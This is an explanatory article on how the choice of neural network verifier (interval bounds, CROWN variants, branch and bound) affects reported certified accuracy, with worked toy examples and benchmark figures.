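# How the choice of verifier changes the certified accuracy reported for a neural network

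## What does a certified accuracy figure measure?

Certified accuracy measures how well a neural network classifier withstands small changes to its input. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a computer program, the verifier, proves that no allowed change alters the prediction. Researchers use it mostly to compare training methods for image classifiers, where the allowed changes are slight shifts in pixel brightness.

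Certified accuracy exists because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. One way to test a network is to attack it by searching for such alterations, but the search can miss some. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe an attack with 200 steps of gradient search and ten random restarts that failed to change a small network's classification of an "eight". Exhaustive search then found an altered image, within the same limits, that the network classified as a "two". A proof covers every allowed alteration, including those an attack would miss.

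### Robustness at one input

Write an image $x$ as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct class. The perturbation set holds every image that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each value:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } j\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 2/255$, each value may change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image, and all the values may change at once. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Even if they could change only by whole steps, each would have five options, and the set would contain $5^{3072}$ images, too many to test one by one.

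The network $f$ gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The margin over another class $i$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of that class:

$$m_i(x') = f_y(x') - f_i(x').$$

The network is robust at $x$ if every margin is positive for every $x'$ in the perturbation set. The set includes $x$ itself, so a robust input is also correctly classified, and an input that gets the same wrong label throughout the set does not count as robust.

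Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore use lower bounds, which the margins provably never fall below. If the lower bound for every other class is positive, the input is robust. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines "verifiably robust" by this condition.

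A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not. Everything below depends on soundness, which is easier to establish for an algorithm on paper than for running code, because computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that existing verifiers gave incorrect verdicts on the NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark, almost all of them within the first few seconds.

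### Proved, refuted or undecided

When a verifier runs on one input, it may prove the input robust, refute robustness with a counterexample (an $x'$ in the perturbation set that the network misclassifies), or do neither and leave the input undecided. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) labels these outcomes "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

An input that a verifier leaves undecided can still be robust. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and two classes. Its true smallest margin is 0.3, so no allowed change alters the prediction. A simple verifier that tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron computes a lower bound of −0.6 on that margin. The bound is correct but too low to prove robustness, and the verifier can't find a counterexample because none exists.

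By convention, an input counts as not certified if the verifier cannot decide whether it is robust. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per image, used a faster approximate method when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that method also failed. They note that their verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy, may be too high as a result. The uncertified images therefore include some that were misclassified or have a known counterexample, and others whose robustness is unknown.

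### Four accuracies in a fixed order

Certified accuracy is usually printed next to two other measures. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and on which a stated attack finds no change that alters the prediction. Between the two kinds of test lies the quantity one would really like to have, the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs at which the network is in fact robust. The four always stand in this order:

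$$\text{certified} \le \text{true robust} \le \text{adversarial} \le \text{natural}.$$

Certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, which is at most adversarial accuracy, which is at most clean accuracy. A sound verifier certifies an input only if it is robust, so the certified inputs are a subset of the robust ones. No attack can find a counterexample for a robust input, so the robust inputs are a subset of those that survive the attack. Adversarial accuracy counts only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy.

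The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy varies from network to network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 78.82% natural, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 2/255$. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the last two figures, which leaves 328 of the 10,000 test images as open cases. Another network in the same benchmark has 56.10% adversarial and 55.99% certified accuracy, which leaves only 11 open cases.

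At the other extreme are networks whose training used attacks alone. One of these reaches 88.67% natural and 72.41% adversarial accuracy, and Mao and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. The evidence for that zero is thin: their verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and proved none. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a larger check on a similar network, with 500 images and up to 600 seconds for each, and obtained 1.2%, or six images, against 73.26% adversarial accuracy on the full test set. (For a network trained the same way on a different dataset, Tiny ImageNet, 17.4% of the first 500 images were provable, so ten images really are too few to go on.)

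The bounds place the true robust accuracy of such a network between about 1% and about 73%, so it might be higher than that of the network with 64.41% certified accuracy, or far lower. A low certified figure may come from a fragile network or from a robust one that the verifier cannot handle, and a reader cannot tell which from the figure alone.

Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on robustness that depends on the network, the verifier and the computing budget. Gowal and colleagues warned in 2018 that verified error "varies greatly with the verification method", and the figure for the CIFAR-10 network above drops from 64.41% to 0.62% when the verifier is interval bounds, the simple kind from the two-input example. If the same verifier runs the same search for longer, it keeps the proofs it had and may add new ones, so for a fixed network the figure can rise towards the true robust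 accuracy but never exceed it.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Given unlimited time, a complete verifier would settle every input, while an incomplete one might not. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each separately. An incomplete verifier computes one set of bounds, usually quickly, and stops. If those bounds are too loose, as in the two-input example, running it again or for longer does not change the result.

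A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every input in finite time, but that time can be exponential in the worst case. Every evaluation therefore sets a timeout, the most time the verifier may spend on one input. With a timeout, a complete verifier is in practice incomplete, because it returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

How often a complete verifier times out depends heavily on the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses a verifier to check simplified versions of networks, limited the complete verifier α,β-CROWN to 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In its main experiments, 1% of the CIFAR-10 instances and 5% of those for TaxiNet, another vision model, timed out. By contrast, a complete verifier failed to resolve any of the ten images above within 1,000 seconds. The paper excluded timed-out cases from its robustness statistics, whereas certified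 accuracy keeps them in the denominator and counts them as failures. Work on certified training has mostly used time limits of ten minutes to half an hour per image, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe challenging cases as often infeasible within reasonable budgets.

### Certified training

Since verifiers fail on most networks, researchers train networks that verifiers can handle. This is certified training. The ideal would be to minimise the worst-case loss,

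$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y),$$

where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct class. Computing this maximum is as hard as verification itself, so training has to approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the point it finds, which is at most the true maximum. The original form of certified training approximates from above: it takes a verifier's lower bounds on the margins and computes the loss as if every margin sat at its lower bound.

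Eight methods recur in the comparisons, and all of them build on one or both of these approximations.

- **IBP**, the method of Gowal and colleagues, computes the loss from interval bounds over the whole perturbation set. Training starts at $\epsilon = 0$ and raises it gradually, because the bounds are very loose at first.
- **CROWN-IBP**, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps interval bounds for the inner layers but bounds the output with linear functions traced back towards the input, which is tighter and costs more.
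- **COLT**, from Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, trains in stages. At each stage it freezes the earlier layers, encloses everything they can output in a convex region, and attacks the remaining layers from inside that region.
- **IBP-R**, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, runs attacks over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be verified. It adds a penalty, computed from interval bounds, on neurons whose input can be either negative or positive within the allowed changes.
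- **SABR**, from Müller and colleagues, attacks first and then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point that the attack found.
- **TAPS** cuts the network in two, with interval bounds for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel.
- **STAPS** is TAPS applied to SABR's small box.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss, $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$. The best weight $\alpha$ in Mao and colleagues' tuning was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and 0.5 at $8/255$.

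With IBP and CROWN-IBP, the verified part of the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The other six methods do not guarantee this, so a low training loss under them proves nothing. Their certificates are no weaker, because a sound verifier checks the network after training, and its proof does not depend on how the network was trained.

### The usual test settings

Most papers report the same five settings on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits) at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $0.3$, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) at $2/255$ and $8/255$, and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) at $1/255$. The network is nearly always CNN7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard. It has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

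The table compares the natural accuracy of an ordinarily trained CNN7, measured by Mao and colleagues, with recent certified training results from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Melis and colleagues combine the IBP loss with guidance from an adversarially trained network and use α,β-CROWN as the verifier.

| Setting | Natural, ordinary training | Natural, certified training | Certified |
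|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

MNIST is close to solved at a perturbation radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, certified training lowers natural accuracy by more than 37 points, and the verifier still certifies only about a third of the test images.

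## How do interval bounds and linear bounds reach different verdicts on the same network?

Interval bounds and linear bounds both give sound lower bounds on the margin, so when only one of them certifies an input, the input is robust and the other bound is too loose to prove it. This looseness comes mostly from neurons that share the same inputs, and it can occur even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

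The network has two classes and three input features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $b$. A perturbation can move $x_1$ and $x_2$ anywhere between −1 and 1 but leaves $b$ alone. The margin of the correct class over the other one is

$$m = b - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Four test inputs all have $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, and their values of $b$ are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Without a perturbation both ReLUs output 0 and the margin equals $b$, so the network classifies all four correctly.

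If both ReLUs receive positive inputs, their outputs add up to $2x_1$. If only one does, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$. Each of these is at most 2, so the true minimum margin is $b - 2$, and three of the four inputs are robust. The input with $b = 1.5$ is not, because its margin at $x = (1, 1)$ is −0.5.

### Interval bounds

An interval has a centre and a radius. For a linear layer $z = Wx + c$ whose inputs have centres $\mu$ and radii $r$, the outputs have

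$$\text{centre } W\mu + c, \qquad \text{radius } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction raises (or lowers) the output, and the sign of the weight only decides which direction that is. The rule for a ReLU is simpler still. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the ends of the new one: $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

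In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have centre 0 and radius 1. The inputs of the two ReLUs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both have centre 0 and radius 2, so they lie in $[-2, 2]$ and the ReLU outputs lie in $[0, 2]$. Subtracting both outputs from $b$ therefore gives $m \ge b - 4$. Interval bounds certify only the input with $b = 4.5$, for a certified accuracy of 25%.

Every step before the subtraction is exact, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ can each reach 2. They cannot both reach 2 at once, because that would require $x_1 = 2$, but the intervals bound each variable separately and cannot express this constraint. The reachable pairs of ReLU outputs fill a triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). The intervals describe the whole square around it, and the unreachable corner (2,2) sets the bound. The intervals cannot be tightened, because that square is already the smallest box containing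 the triangle. Müller and colleagues make the same point about their two-input network, where the tightest possible box after the first ReLU layer already contains many unreachable points.

The problem disappears with a single ReLU. Mao and colleagues introduce interval bounds using the function $2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ on the same input range. The rules give a lower bound of 0, which is the true minimum, reached at $x = (1,1)$.

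Nor does the loss need a ReLU. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ equals $2x_1$ and stays within $[-2, 2]$, but adding the two intervals gives $[-4, 4]$. Gowal and colleagues remove one case of this at the very end of the network, by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that forms the margin. Suppose that a neuron's output $h$ lies between 1 and 2, that the correct class has score $2h$ and that the other class has score $h$. Separate intervals put the scores in $[2, 4]$ and $[1, 2]$, and the margin's lower bound is $2 - 2 = 0$, which is not enough for a proof. After merging, the margin is simply $h$, with a lower bound of 1. Two programs that both go by the name of interval bounds can therefore disagree on an input if only one of them merges the last layer. (The example network is already written as a margin, so its interval bound of $b - 4$ includes the merging.)

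Merging does not tighten the bounds in the layers before the last. An overestimate in one of these layers widens the intervals that enter the next, which can then widen them further.

### Linear bounds

A linear bound limits a neuron's value by a linear function of earlier neurons, and the verifier substitutes numbers only at the end. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) built the verifier CROWN on this idea in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, published the following year, treats ReLUs in essentially the same way.

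Linear layers need no approximation. ReLUs do, but only some of them. If the input $z$ of a ReLU has a range $[l, u]$ with $l \ge 0$, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, the output is always 0. Both are linear already. The remaining ReLUs, with $l < 0 < u$, are the unstable neurons, and the verifier encloses each of them between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

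The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. It is furthest above the ReLU at the kink, $z = 0$, where the gap is $-ul/(u-l)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin, a procedure known as back-substitution:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last layer of ReLU outputs.
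2. Replace each ReLU output by one of its lines. Where its coefficient is positive, a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line. Where the coefficient is negative, it needs the upper line.
3. The result is linear in the ReLU inputs $z$. Substitute the linear layer that computes them, which expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer's ReLU outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's input $x$ remains.

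This gives a single inequality, $m \ge a \cdot x + d$, that holds for every allowed $x$. If each feature can move by up to $\epsilon$ from its original value in $x_0$, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

$$a \cdot x_0 + d - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j|.$$

With linear bounds, terms from different neurons can cancel in the formula before any numbers are substituted. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that linear bounds therefore add no error on a chain of linear functions, whereas intervals can, as the sum $z_1 + z_2$ showed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that interval bounds push "independent ranges forward", while back-substitution preserves the linear dependencies between neurons.

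Now the example again. Both ReLUs have the range $[-2, 2]$, so the upper line is $2(z+2)/4 = z/2 + 1$. Both enter the margin with a minus sign, so both need that upper line:

$$m \;\ge\; b - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) \;=\; b - 2 - \tfrac{z_1 + z_2}{2} \;=\; b - 2 - x_1.$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on $x_2$. It is smallest at $x_1 = 1$, where it equals $b - 3$, so linear bounds certify the inputs with $b = 3.5$ and $b = 4.5$.

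| Test input | Interval bound, $b - 4$ | Linear bound, $b - 3$ | True minimum, $b - 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1.5$ | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| $b = 2.5$ | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b = 3.5$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $b = 4.5$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Share with a positive value | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The same network on the same four inputs has a certified accuracy of 25% or 50%, depending on the verifier, and a true robust accuracy of 75%.

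The linear bound is still 1 too low, entirely because of the upper lines. At $x = (1, 1)$, the first ReLU receives 2, where its line is exact, but the second receives 0, where its line gives 1 instead of 0. At $x = (1, 0)$, both ReLUs receive 1, and each line is 0.5 too high. Each line is the best available for its own neuron, but their errors add up to 1 wherever $x_1 = 1$.

### Choosing the lower slopes

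The upper line has no freedom once $l$ and $u$ are known, but the slope of the lower line does. Zhang and colleagues set it in 2018 by a simple rule: $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. The rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

$$\alpha\,\frac{l^2}{2} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{u^2}{2}.$$

This expression is linear in $\alpha$, so its minimum is always at $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the new rule raised the average radius within which the verifier could rule out a randomly chosen wrong class from 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%.

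However, minimizing the area for each neuron need not give the best bound on the margin. If we flip both signs in the example, the margin becomes $m = b + \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2)$. Its true minimum is $b$, because both ReLUs can output 0 together, and interval bounds give exactly this value. A linear bound now needs the lower line for each ReLU. Since $u = |l| = 2$, the 2018 rule picks slope 1, and the bound becomes $b + z_1 + z_2 = b + 2x_1$, which falls to $b - 2$. For an input with $b = 1.5$, interval bounds certify the prediction, but linear bounds with this rule do not, because their lower bound on the margin is $-0.5$.

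Interval bounds are sometimes tighter than linear bounds. In their 2019 paper on CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and verified it with both methods. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the test images, while CROWN certified only 34.74%. Interval bounds also certified more images on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, but only by about two percentage points. The slope rule is one plausible cause, because a lower line of slope 1 allows a ReLU output to be negative, which intervals never do. An evaluation can avoid this problem by running both verifiers and accepting a proof from either, which is sound because both verifiers are sound. Mao and colleagues do this with interval bounds and CROWN-IBP bounds, then pass only the inputs that neither certifies to a slower complete verifier.

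The other remedy is to search for better slopes. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat every $\alpha$ as a variable and adjust all of them by gradient steps that raise the lower bound on the margin. Their method, now called α-CROWN, moves any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps, and a positive bound is still a proof. In the example with flipped signs, the bound as a function of the slopes is $b - 2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$. Gradient steps lower the slopes to 0 and recover the true minimum, $b$.

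Linear bounds are usually judged against the bound from a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that a standard solver can solve exactly. For each unstable neuron, the program requires the output $h$ to satisfy $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ and to lie on or below the upper line. These constraints form a triangle around the ReLU. The lower line $\alpha z$ is a weighted average of the lower bounds $0$ and $z$. If the ranges $[l, u]$ stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program.

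α-CROWN can do better than that, because the ranges need not stay fixed. For neurons deeper in the network, $l$ and $u$ themselves come from linear bounds with slopes in them, so the same gradient steps can narrow the ranges and bring the upper lines down as well. A linear program has to keep the ranges constant, because making them variables would make the problem non-linear. In a demonstration by Xu and colleagues, the bound with rule-based slopes started far below that of the linear program and soon overtook it during 200 steps of optimisation. They also report that the optimisation can run one or two orders of magnitude faster on a graphics processor than solving the linear program.

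None of this helps with the original four inputs. Both ReLUs enter that margin with a minus sign, so the bound uses only their upper lines and has no $\alpha$ to optimise. Those lines depend on the range $[-2, 2]$, which is already exact and can't be narrowed. α-CROWN and the linear program therefore both give a lower bound of $b - 3$, and the input with $b = 2.5$ stays undecided. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classes α-CROWN, like CROWN and interval bounds, as sound but incomplete. Splitting the unstable neurons into cases, as branch and bound does, would settle this input.

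### Full CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds

Every upper line requires a range $[l, u]$ for the neuron's input, and methods based on linear bounds differ in how they compute it. In the first hidden layer, interval bounds and back-substitution give the same exact ranges. From the second layer on, there are two common ways to compute the range.

To find the range of each inner neuron, full CROWN treats the neuron as the output of a smaller network and runs a separate back-substitution from it to the input. Li and colleagues describe this as the simplest and tightest way to obtain the ranges. CROWN-IBP takes all of these ranges from interval bounds and runs back-substitution only once, from the output.

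Adding one neuron is enough to make interval bounds and linear bounds reach different verdicts. Let $z_3 = \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2) - 3$, let the margin be $m = b - \text{ReLU}(z_3)$, and take a test input with $b = 0.5$. The two inner ReLUs sum to at most 2, so $z_3$ is always negative and the last ReLU always outputs 0. The margin is therefore 0.5 everywhere, and the input is robust.

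- **Interval bounds** let the two ReLUs add up to 4, so $z_3$ has the range $[-3, 1]$ and the last ReLU can output as much as 1. The bound is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$.
- **CROWN-IBP bounds** start from the same range, $[-3, 1]$, which makes the upper line $(z_3 + 3)/4$. Back-substitution turns this into $(2 + x_1)/4$, at most 0.75, and the bound is −0.25.
- **Full CROWN** first runs back-substitution from $z_3$ itself and finds $z_3 \le (2 + x_1) - 3 \le 0$. The neuron is not unstable after all, the ReLU outputs 0, and the bound is the true margin, 0.5.

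Only full CROWN certifies the input. CROWN-IBP uses the same lines and the same back-substitution for the output, and differs only in the range it uses for one inner neuron.

The names don't always make clear which bounds a verifier used. A column headed "CROWN" in a table of results may contain either kind of bound, and "CROWN-IBP" is also the name of a training method. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues called the full version "ordinary CROWN" and used "CROWN-style" for the bounds in CROWN-IBP's backward pass. The verifier also varies by setting within that paper. According to a footnote to the main table of results, the verified error for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ comes from CROWN-IBP bounds, while most of the other settings use interval bounds. To interpret a certified figure, a reader has to find out which bounds the verifier used for the inner neurons as well as for the output.

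### What the bounds cost

Interval bounds are still used, although they are looser, because they need much less computation than linear bounds. In a fully connected network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, a forward pass, which computes the scores for one image, takes a number of operations proportional to $Ln^2$. Interval bounds take about twice as many, because each linear layer needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their radii.

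CROWN-IBP carries one row of coefficients for each of the $K$ classes back through the network from the output, which adds work proportional to $K$ forward passes. Full CROWN does this for every neuron in every layer, which Zhang and colleagues estimate takes roughly $Ln$ forward passes for $L$ layers of $n$ neurons. With seven layers of 1,024 neurons and ten classes, interval bounds take about 2 forward passes, CROWN-IBP bounds about 12 and full CROWN about 7,000. These figures describe how the work grows, and actual running times can be closer together because a graphics processor handles many rows at once.

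Full CROWN was also difficult to run efficiently on convolutional networks, which most of the benchmarks use. It has to multiply the matrices of neighbouring convolutional layers, and in 2019 there were no efficient operations for this on graphics processors. CROWN-IBP avoids this multiplication because its back-substitution starts from a small final layer and can then use the standard transposed convolution.

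α-CROWN repeats the backward computation at every gradient step. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) counts $T$ full backward passes for $T$ steps and treats DeepPoly as the special case $T = 0$, with each slope set to 0 or 1 by a rule.

This extra computation matters more in training than in verification. A verifier runs once per test image, and even in 2018 CROWN took only about a minute on one processor core to produce a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. A training method has to compute bounds for every training image in every pass over the data, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that full CROWN was too slow for training large networks. By Mao and colleagues' count, a training step with interval bounds takes twice as much computation as an ordinary step, and a CROWN-IBP step takes four times as much. CROWN-IBP's figure is that low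 only because of loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the training loss directly instead of the margin over each class, so the computation no longer grows with the number of classes.

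## What does a branch-and-bound verifier add?

Branch and bound removes the error of the upper lines, which left the input with $b = 2.5$ undecided. It splits an unstable neuron into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so neither needs the upper line. Together the cases cover the whole perturbation set, so if the margin is positive in both, it is positive everywhere.

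### The loop

For one input and one margin, a typical verifier of this kind works as follows.

1. **Attack.** Search for a counterexample with an ordinary adversarial attack. If the attack succeeds, the input is not robust and the work ends here.
2. **Bound.** Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the input is proved for this margin.
3. **Choose.** Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron.
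4. **Split.** Create one case in which the neuron's input is at most 0 and one in which it is at least 0.
5. **Bound each case.** Drop the cases with a positive bound and put the others on a list of open cases.
6. **Repeat** steps 3 to 5 on the open cases. An empty list is a proof. A counterexample in any case refutes robustness. If time runs out first, the input stays undecided.

The bounding step also produces a candidate counterexample with little extra computation. A linear bound takes its lowest value at some allowed image, and the verifier can run that image through the network to check whether its true margin is negative. Memory limits can also end the search. The algorithm in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) stops if the list of open cases grows past a set length.

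With ten classes, the verifier has to complete this loop for nine margins.

### Two splits settle the third input

The margin in the running example is $m = b - \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$, with $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. For $b = 2.5$ the linear bound is $0.5 - x_1$, which is lowest at $x_1 = 1$. Wherever $x_1 = 1$, the true margin is $b - 2 = 0.5$, so the candidate is not a counterexample and the verifier has to split. (For $b = 1.5$ the same candidate has a margin of −0.5, which refutes that input before any split.)

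The two neurons are equally good choices here. Suppose the verifier takes $z_1$.

- If $z_1 \le 0$, the first ReLU outputs 0. Only the second still needs its upper line, and $m \ge 2.5 - (z_2/2 + 1)$. Since $z_2$ is at most 2, the bound is 0.5 and this case is proved.
- If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $z_1$, and $m \ge 2.5 - z_1 - (z_2/2 + 1) = 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$. At $x = (1, 1)$ this is −0.5, no better than before the split. The second neuron is to blame, because its line still gives 1 at that point where the ReLU gives 0.

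So the verifier splits the unresolved case again, on $z_2$. The margin is exactly $2.5 - z_1$ when $z_2 \le 0$ and exactly $2.5 - z_1 - z_2 = 2.5 - 2x_1$ when $z_2 \ge 0$, and it is at least 0.5 in both cases.

| Case | Lower bound for $b = 2.5$ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 | Split on $z_1$ |
| $z_1 \le 0$ | 0.5 | Proved |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | −0.5 | Split on $z_2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$ | 0.5 | Proved |
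| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ | 0.5 | Proved |

The verifier now certifies three of the four inputs, so the certified accuracy is 75%, which equals the true robust accuracy. If the verifier were limited to one split, the case $z_1 \ge 0$ would remain open, the input would stay undecided and certified accuracy would fall back to 50%. The verifier would have proved robustness on half of the input's perturbation set, but an input counts as certified only when the proof covers the whole set.

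### How the number of cases grows

Splitting all $N$ unstable neurons in a network produces up to $2^N$ cases. The example has two unstable neurons and could have needed four final cases, but it needed three because the case $z_1 \le 0$ was proved without splitting $z_2$. All the savings in branch and bound come from proving cases before every unstable neuron has been split. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), the reason for tightening the bounds after each split is to limit the growth of the search tree.

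A small difference in the share of unstable neurons can therefore greatly increase the number of cases in the worst case. Mao and colleagues estimated by sampling that at least 0.97% of the neurons are unstable in a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at $2/255$, and at least 1.53% in one trained with MTL-IBP. In a network with 10,000 ReLUs, those percentages would give 97 and 153 unstable neurons, and the 56 extra would multiply the largest possible number of cases by $2^{56}$, or about 72 million billion.

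No verifier finishes searching trees of that size. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on three small CIFAR-10 networks with 100 problems each, where a problem is one image and one wrong class. On the network called Base, the search made about 208,000 branches on average, which is fewer than the number of final cases that 18 unstable neurons can produce. The guarantee of completeness depends on splitting every unstable neuron, but they write that in most real scenarios the verifier either finishes or times out before it has done so.

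The outcome depends on how early the bounds turn positive, and that depends partly on which neurons the verifier splits. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the scalability of the whole method depends on this choice. Trying every neuron and keeping the best would be too slow for all but the smallest networks. A common rule, BaBSR, instead scores each neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would raise the bound. Another, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, computes actual bounds for them and keeps the best. On Base, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the share of timeouts from 6% to 3%.

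A verifier can split the range of an input feature instead of a neuron. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists both options. Splitting the input suits controllers with only a few inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel value changes very little.

### β-CROWN: putting the splits into the bounds

A split makes one ReLU linear and restricts the allowed images to those that satisfy the new condition, such as $z_1 \ge 0$. Ordinary linear bounds use the linearity but not the restriction, because back-substitution ends with a minimum over the whole perturbation set, including images that violate the condition.

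The example with flipped signs shows the loss. Its margin is $m = b + \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2)$, and with $b = 1.5$ α-CROWN proves that the margin is positive without splitting. Suppose a verifier splits on $z_1$. In the case $z_1 \ge 0$, with a lower slope of 0 for the second neuron, the bound is $m \ge 1.5 + z_1$, which is at least 1.5. But back-substitution minimizes this bound over the full square, where $z_1$ can fall to −2, so it returns −0.5, which is worse than the bound without the split.

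β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, repairs this with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for each split neuron. In the case $z_1 \ge 0$, the product $\beta z_1$ is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the bound, which therefore remains valid:

$$m \;\ge\; 1.5 + z_1 - \beta z_1 \;=\; 1.5 + (1 - \beta)\,z_1.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the bound no longer depends on $z_1$ and equals 1.5, even when the minimum is taken over the full square. For a case with $z_1 \le 0$, the verifier adds $\beta z_1$ instead. In a deep network, it inserts these terms at each ReLU layer during back-substitution, then adjusts all the multipliers and the slopes $\alpha$ together by gradient steps (20 in the published experiments). Every non-negative value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound.

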